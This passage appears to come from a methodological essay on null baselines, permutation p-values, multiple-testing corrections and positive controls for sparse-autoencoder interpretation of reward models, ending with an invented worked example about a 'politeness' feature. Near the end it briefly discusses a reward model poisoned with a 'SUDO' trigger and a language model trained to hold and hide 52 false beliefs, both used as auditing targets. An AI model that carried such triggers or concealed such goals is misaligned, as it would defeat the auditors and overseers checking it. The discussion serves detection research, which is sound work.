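The effect on the preference is also unclear, because it depends on both responses. Shi and colleagues report the effect on a rejected response for only one pair, in which the chosen score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected score didn't change. A stronger test would multiply the activations of other features that are equally active on the same chosen responses, scale the edits to the same length, and compare the changes in the gap between chosen and rejected scores.

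Their larger experiments change the training data instead of the model's activations. They ranked preference pairs by 32 safety features, reversed the labels of the top 5%, and trained a new reward model. For the smaller of their two models, accuracy on safety questions fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while accuracy on chat rose slightly. Reversing randomly chosen pairs left safety accuracy at 92.8%.

The features therefore identify pairs that matter for learning about safety. But the null consists of random pairs, so it doesn't test the claim about particular features. Ranking the pairs by 32 random features with similar firing rates would show how much the choice of features adds. One ablation suggests that the result doesn't depend on a very specific dictionary. An SAE trained only on general text lowered safety accuracy to 73.8% at the same 5% reversal rate, although it did much less damage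 than the full method when fewer labels were reversed.

### Directions removed from the reward head

Liu and colleagues train an SAE-like network in which particular features stand for named attributes, such as length, confidence and flattery. For each attribute they compute $C$, the covariance between the hidden state and the feature's activation, and subtract part of the reward head's component along it:

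$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the new head's output does not depend on the direction $C$. The hidden states stay the same, so no later layer can compensate, and the formula gives the exact change in score. For each new dataset, the method selects which attributes to remove without using data on which responses people preferred.

Removing several attributes raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, 18.0 on a set of user votes where style conflicts with preference, and 6.9 on a benchmark of judging biases. The gain on the user votes is the weakest evidence, because accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8% and random scores would have reached 50%. On the other two benchmarks, average accuracy started above 50% and still rose, which noise can't explain.

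The main text compares the covariance directions with the decoder directions of the same features. Removing a single attribute using its covariance direction gains 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks, while using the decoder direction gains only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. A decoder direction therefore does not reliably show what to remove from the head, even if the feature detects the attribute well.

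The difference may partly reflect the size of the edit. Covariance directions tend to align with the directions along which hidden states vary most. If the head has the same cosine with two directions, and hidden states vary ten times as much along one of them, removing that one changes the scores ten times as much. Liu and colleagues also choose $\lambda$ to change the scores as much as possible without losing too much accuracy on held-out preferences. To build a matched null, one would compute the covariance direction of a random feature, choose $\lambda$ by the same rule, and compare edits that change the scores equally.

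Liu and colleagues also used the edited head in training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot with a Mistral-based reward model, once with the original head and once with the edited one. With the edited head, the chatbot gave shorter answers (285 words instead of 331), and another language model rated them slightly higher (4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29). A head damaged at random would be unlikely to produce this result, but a random feature's covariance direction might also shorten the answers if hidden states vary strongly with length. Crediting the improvement to the named attributes therefore still requires the matched comparison.

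## Computing the p-value and reporting the result

Whatever the null baseline, the last step is a count. The researcher has one statistic $T_{\text{obs}}$ from the real system and $B$ statistics $T_1, \dots, T_B$ from null baselines. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If 30 of 1,000 random heads do at least as well as the real one, $p = 31/1001 \approx 0.031$.

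The added 1 counts the real head. If the null hypothesis is true, the real head is just one more random head, so when ranked with 20 null heads it is equally likely to place anywhere from first to 21st. It comes first with probability 1/21, or 0.048, which matches the formula. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the rule for shuffles by counting the original arrangement of the data among the shuffled ones.

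Many researchers leave the 1 out and report the plain share of null values. With 20 null draws and a 5% threshold, they would accept any result that at most one null value matches or beats. This happens by chance with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended rate. The plain share can also be exactly zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests could remove them, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. With the same number of permutations, a dictionary of 65,536 features would have about 65 such p-values.

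The formula is valid for any number of draws $B$, but $B$ limits how small and how precise the p-value can be. The minimum is 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. If the true probability is 0.04, 100 draws will usually give a p-value between 0.02 and 0.09, while 10,000 draws will give one between 0.036 and 0.044. More draws can't fix a badly chosen null, such as one built from random unit vectors, which don't reflect the directions hidden states tend to point in.

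### Testing a whole dictionary

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. They had tested each place separately, without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a language model. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through a BERT network with random weights and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the reviews' sentiment. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers expect an ordinary correction to remove these, because they are chance results. Sentiment probes, however, do better than guessing on random networks, so their success would survive any correction,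 and detecting the problem requires a different null.

A reward model researcher who tests 65,536 features at the 5% level should expect about 3,300 to pass by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/65{,}536 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. With $B$ null draws, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so the researcher needs about 1.3 million draws before any feature can pass. This is feasible for random unit vectors, because each draw takes only one multiplication with the dictionary, but not for scrambled-label heads. Eldagla and colleagues needed about three minutes of CPU time for one fit, and at that rate 1.3 million fits would take about seven and a half years of CPU time.

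The maximum-statistic method, which Westfall and Young described in 1993, needs far fewer draws:

1. Compute the statistic for every feature in the real system.
2. Draw one null baseline and compute the statistic for every feature in it.
3. Keep only the largest of these values.
4. Repeat the last two steps $B$ times, which gives $B$ maxima.
5. Compare each real feature with the maxima, using the same formula as before.

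Take three features and four null draws, with invented values:

| | Citations | Politeness | Bold type | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real head | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 | |
| Null 1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Null 2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Null 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Null 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Politeness's score of 2.6 exceeds all four nulls in its own column, which gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/5. But two of the four maxima exceed 2.6, so its corrected p-value is 3/5. The citations score exceeds every maximum, so its p-value remains 1/5 after correction. With 999 draws, a feature passes at the 5% level if at most 49 maxima reach its value, whether the dictionary has three features or 65,536.

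The method controls the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of even one false positive among all the features. It also adjusts for similarity between features. If a dictionary contained every feature ten times, Bonferroni would still correct for 65,536 tests, while this method would in effect correct for about 6,554. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) shows that the maximum statistic is slightly less strict than Bonferroni even for independent tests. A sequential version repeats the procedure without the features that have already passed, and *Permutation-based multiple testing when fitting many generalized linear models* (2024) describes it as slower but more powerful.

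Every feature's statistic is compared with the same set of maxima, so the statistics need a common scale. If the statistic is the average contribution to the score gap, a feature that is active on nearly every response can have a null distribution ten times as wide as a rare feature's, and it will then produce most of the maxima. The rare feature's statistic could be far outside its own null distribution and still not be significant. Dividing each feature's real and null statistics by the standard deviation of its null values solves this.

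A less strict goal is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a list of 200 features should contain about ten false ones at most, on average. This suits a researcher who wants leads to follow up. It offers little protection to a reader who goes through the 200 and picks the ten that concern politeness, because those could be the ten false ones. For a claim about one particular feature, the family-wise rate is the safer choice.

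Controlling the false discovery rate may also take more null draws than using the maximum statistic. With 999 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure accepts no features unless at least 1,311 have that p-value. Accepting a list of 200 features takes about 6,550 draws.

### Choosing the feature and testing it

Researchers often use a set of preference pairs to search the dictionary for a feature, then test the feature on the same pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the raters' labels are random. The share of pairs in which a given feature is more active on the chosen response then has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points around 50%. The best of 65,536 features would reach about 57% on these pairs but fall back to about 50% on new ones.

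If the search uses one half of the data and the test uses the other, no correction for the search is necessary, because only the selected feature is tested. All responses to a prompt should be in the same half. An alternative is to use all the data and repeat the search in every null draw, which is what the maximum statistic does. Reward alignment doesn't depend on the data, so it is the same in both halves and always needs the maximum statistic.

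The real system and the nulls also have to get the same number of attempts. If a researcher trains five SAEs on the real hidden states and reports the best, each null draw should be the best of five too.

Repeating an analysis with new random seeds may look like replication, but every run uses the same pairs. Eldagla and colleagues measured how much this matters for a reward direction fitted to the preferences of 941 raters:

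| What differs between two fits | Cosine between the directions |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 0.9999 |
| Division into training and test data | 0.86 |
| Raters (two halves with nobody in common) | 0.37 |

A different group of raters gave a substantially different direction, although the directions from ten seeds had a cosine of 0.9999, so agreement across seeds overstates how certain the direction is. The scores changed little between the two halves, with a correlation of 0.92, and each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as that half's own direction did. A claim about scores would therefore be much more reliable here than a list of the features most aligned with the direction.

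The method for computing error bars should keep pairs that share a prompt or a rater together, as the null draws do. A simple method is to resample whole prompts, or whole raters, with replacement and recompute the statistic each time. If the activations are stored, this doesn't require rerunning the model.

### Size as well as significance

With enough data, a trivial effect becomes significant. Suppose a feature's contribution typically differs by 0.8 points between two responses but is only 0.01 points higher for the chosen response on average. With 80,000 pairs, that average is 3.5 standard errors from zero and the p-value is about 0.0002. If the average score gap is several points, the feature explains almost none of it. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, therefore recommends looking at the estimated effect as well as the p-value. Hemerik would still keep p-values, which some researchers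 want to drop, because a large estimate from a small sample is "highly dubious".

A paper should report the effect as the excess over the null, in units a reader can judge. If the ten largest contributions make up 42% of the score gap under the real head and 38% on average under null heads, the excess is 4 percentage points. The number of standard deviations above the null is also useful, but it can mislead when the null draws are nearly identical. If all the null heads gave between 37% and 39%, the real head would be many standard deviations above them, but the excess would still be only 4 points.

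### What a failure means

A feature may fail to beat a null because it has no effect beyond what the null contains, because it is too rare in the test data for the test to detect its effect, or because the null is so strict that it contains the effect. Hemerik writes that when a test doesn't reject the null, "we simply do not make a claim at all".

*UNMASK* (2026) reports an example of this ambiguity. It searches text datasets for superficial cues that predict the label. On RewardBench 2 it found several, including length and formatting, but in the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues was significant. The paper acknowledges that this subset may have no such cues, or only cues that its candidates can't express.

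A failure to beat the null baseline removes the support for the original claim. If politeness does no better than a length-matched shuffle, the data do not support "rewards politeness" over "rewards length". To claim that politeness has no effect, the researcher needs a confidence interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter, and evidence that the analysis can detect an effect of that size.

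### Planting a preference

A positive control provides that evidence. The researcher plants a known preference and checks whether the analysis finds it.

Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from modeling raters separately, so they planted a signal to test whether their method could detect individual preferences at all. In the differences between paired responses' hidden states, they replaced the component along a chosen direction with one of their own. Half of the simulated raters preferred more of this component and half preferred less. The method predicted 54% of held-out choices without the planted signal and 83% with a signal half as long as a typical difference.

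This shows that the method can work, but the planted signal was very strong. If the differences were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, a typical difference would have a component of 1/64 of its length along a given direction, so the planted component was about 32 times as large. A signal eight times that size gave about the same accuracy. The limit of detection must therefore lie below the weakest signal planted, and the experiment doesn't show whether the method would detect a preference of realistic strength.

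Their other positive control shows why accuracy is the wrong thing to check. They invented 60 raters with known tastes and had them judge the same 1,200 responses. A direction fitted to each rater predicted 91% of that rater's choices, against 52% for a single shared direction. But the method matched only about half of the raters to their own true direction rather than another rater's. For an attribution, the control has to test whether the planted feature ranks first.

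*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also tested detection of a planted flaw, the "SUDO" trigger in the poisoned reward model. Poisoned examples made up 10% of that model's training data. A small classifier had to recognize pairs with the trigger, using either the model's raw activations or SAE features averaged over each response:

| Dataset | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.3% | 92.7% |
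| Truthfulness | 88.7% | 99.3% |

The SAE features clearly make the trigger easier to detect, but the classifier learned from labeled examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have. The comparison also lacks a random dictionary baseline. Both an SAE and a random dictionary transform each token's activations before averaging, so part of the advantage may come from that transformation instead of the learned features.

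Known structure in the data can be used in place of a planted preference. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with five heads, called experts, and a router that weights them by prompt. The prompts came from four categories, but the models were not given the category labels. With a training penalty that encouraged the router to pick few experts, the experts covered all four categories, and 84.8% of the prompts most strongly routed to an expert belonged to its main category. Without the penalty, the router weighted all experts almost equally and the figure was 60.8%, so this is a more useful reference level than zero.

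Researchers have planted more elaborate preferences in language models. *Diff Mining* (2026) examines a model whose developers trained it to believe 52 false claims about reward models, such as that they favor recipes containing chocolate, and then to hide those beliefs. Comparing the model's word predictions before and after training revealed words tied to the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another of the claims. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an automated auditor looked for biases planted in medical language models. It succeeded more often with models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). A reward model that outputs only a score has no written reasoning to inspect, so success rates from language models may overstate how often an auditor would find a bias planted in a reward model.

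The chocolate preference would be a good one to plant in a reward model, because raters probably don't have it. A researcher could relabel some of the training pairs so that the response mentioning chocolate wins, train the model, and give it to a colleague who doesn't know what to look for. A second model, trained with the same number of labels changed at random, would show the effect of relabeling alone. Repeating this with fewer and fewer relabeled pairs would show how weak a preference the analysis can still find.

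### A complete example

All figures in this example are invented. A reward model has an SAE with 65,536 features just before its head. While searching 2,000 preference pairs, a researcher notices a feature that activates on phrases such as "thank you" and "happy to help". The researcher claims that the model learned from its raters to reward politeness. For the tests, the researcher sets aside another 2,000 pairs, each with a different prompt.

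The feature's direction has a cosine of 0.30 with the reward head. The researcher draws 999 random covariance-matched heads and records each one's largest cosine with any feature in the dictionary. These maxima average 0.22, and eight reach 0.30, so $p = 9/1000 = 0.009$. The reward head is therefore more closely aligned with this feature than a random head usually is with any feature in the dictionary.

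On the test pairs, the feature contributes an average of 0.060 points more to the chosen response than to the rejected one, which is 4% of the average score gap of 1.5 points. In 9,999 rounds of random sign flips, the average is at least 0.060 only three times. This gives $p = (3 + 1)/(9{,}999 + 1) = 0.0004$, which indicates that the feature tracks the raters' preferences.

Many papers would stop here and report that the model rewards politeness.

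Polite responses also tend to be longer, so the researcher uses length-matched shuffles. The researcher sorts the pairs by difference in length into 20 bands of 100 pairs and shuffles the feature's differences (longer response minus shorter) within each band. The shuffled averages have a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.017. Of 9,999 shuffles, 3,599 reach the observed average of 0.060, so $p = 3{,}600/10{,}000 = 0.36$.

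Pooling the 20 bands into two halves shows roughly where the 0.054 comes from. In the half with the larger length differences, raters chose the longer response 70% of the time, and the feature contributed 0.24 points more to the longer response. Even if politeness had no influence of its own, the feature would favor the chosen response by an average of $(0.70 - 0.30) \times 0.24 = 0.096$ points. In the other half, the figures are 54% and 0.15 points, which give 0.012 points. The average of the two halves is 0.054.

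That leaves an excess of 0.006 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.027 to 0.039. To find out what the test could have detected, the researcher relabels pairs within the bands until politeness has a true excess of 0.05 points, and repeats this 100 times. The test detects the excess 91 times, but only 33 times when the excess is 0.02 points. So a strong preference for politeness is unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

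The reward model uses the feature, and the feature tracks the raters' choices. But the results don't justify naming the feature "politeness", because "long response" explains them as well, and only the third test could have shown this.

| | Random heads | Sign flips | Length-matched shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | Cosine with the reward head | Contribution to chosen minus rejected | The same |
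| The null keeps | Hidden states and dictionary | Size of every difference | Differences and their link with length |
| Observed value | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Null mean (standard deviation) | 0.22 (0.024) | 0 (0.018) | 0.054 (0.017) |
| Null draws | 999 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Correction | Maximum over 65,536 features | None, feature chosen on other pairs | None, feature chosen on other pairs |
| p-value | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.36 |
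| Positive control | Not run | Not run | Finds 0.05 in 91 of 100 runs |

A published result needs little more than a table like this, with the exact claim, the number of features searched and the unit that the shuffles kept together. The table should also include failed tests. Without the last column, a reader would conclude that the politeness feature was real.

Running three tests needs no further correction, because the claim has to pass all of them. If the claim is false, at least one of the nulls is true, and the chance of passing that test, and so of passing all three, is at most 5%. A researcher who accepted the claim if any one test succeeded would need a correction.

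### Which tests to run first

Failing one test is enough to reject a claim, so it makes sense to run the fastest tests first. On one A100 GPU, Nadaf needed about 10 seconds to compute the contributions for one pair, 30 minutes to patch all 64 components, and 8 to 24 hours to train an SAE on one layer. Eldagla and colleagues trained an SAE in 15 minutes, but used only one stored activation per response.

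| Test | What has to run again | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips and matched shuffles | Only the statistic | Minutes for thousands of draws |
| Random heads | Products of the head and the dictionary | Minutes for thousands of draws |
| Scrambled-label heads | The fit of the head | 3 minutes per draw on a CPU |
| Matched random features | The model, after each edit | 28 seconds per edit and pair |
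| Partly frozen SAEs | SAE training | 15 minutes to 24 hours per draw |
| Untrained networks | Hidden states, SAE and head | Slightly more than an SAE per draw |
| Reward models trained on scrambled preferences | Everything | A full training run and an SAE per draw |

The 28 seconds come from dividing Nadaf's 30 minutes by 64. At that rate, testing 20 matched random features on 200 pairs would take 31 hours, though processing pairs in batches should be faster.

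The time needed to train SAEs limits how many nulls the later tests can use. At 8 to 24 hours each, 20 null SAEs take between one and three weeks on one GPU. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.048, so the real SAE has to beat all 20 to get below 0.05. With only three null SAEs, the p-value can't fall below 0.25, and it is better to report the four results side by side without one. Three null SAEs are still more informative than none, particularly if one of them does as well as the real SAE.

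### Exploratory work

Some researchers see no need for significance tests while they are still exploring. They look through a reward model's features to get ideas, and a test could discard a good idea because the first 50 pairs were too few. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that generates hypotheses from its recommendations. Nadaf likewise recommends attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims.

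The exemption is reasonable as long as researchers treat the results as hypotheses. But readers can easily mistake a list of top features with readable names for findings, and the next paper may cite it that way. A researcher can prevent this by calling the list exploratory, saying how many features the search covered, and testing any feature that matters on new pairs. The quickest nulls to run are also useful during exploration. In the example, a few minutes of random heads and length-matched shuffles would have shown the researcher that politeness was a poor lead before they spent time patching it.

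*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no null or error bars. This answers the claim that an explanation needs no null if it is useful, for instance if editing a feature makes a reward model more accurate. In the poisoned reward model, suppressing random features restored almost as many of the paraphrased preferences as suppressing the selected ones did, which supports the paper's argument. Someone who only wants the higher accuracy can still use the edit, but has no reason to credit the gain to the selected features.
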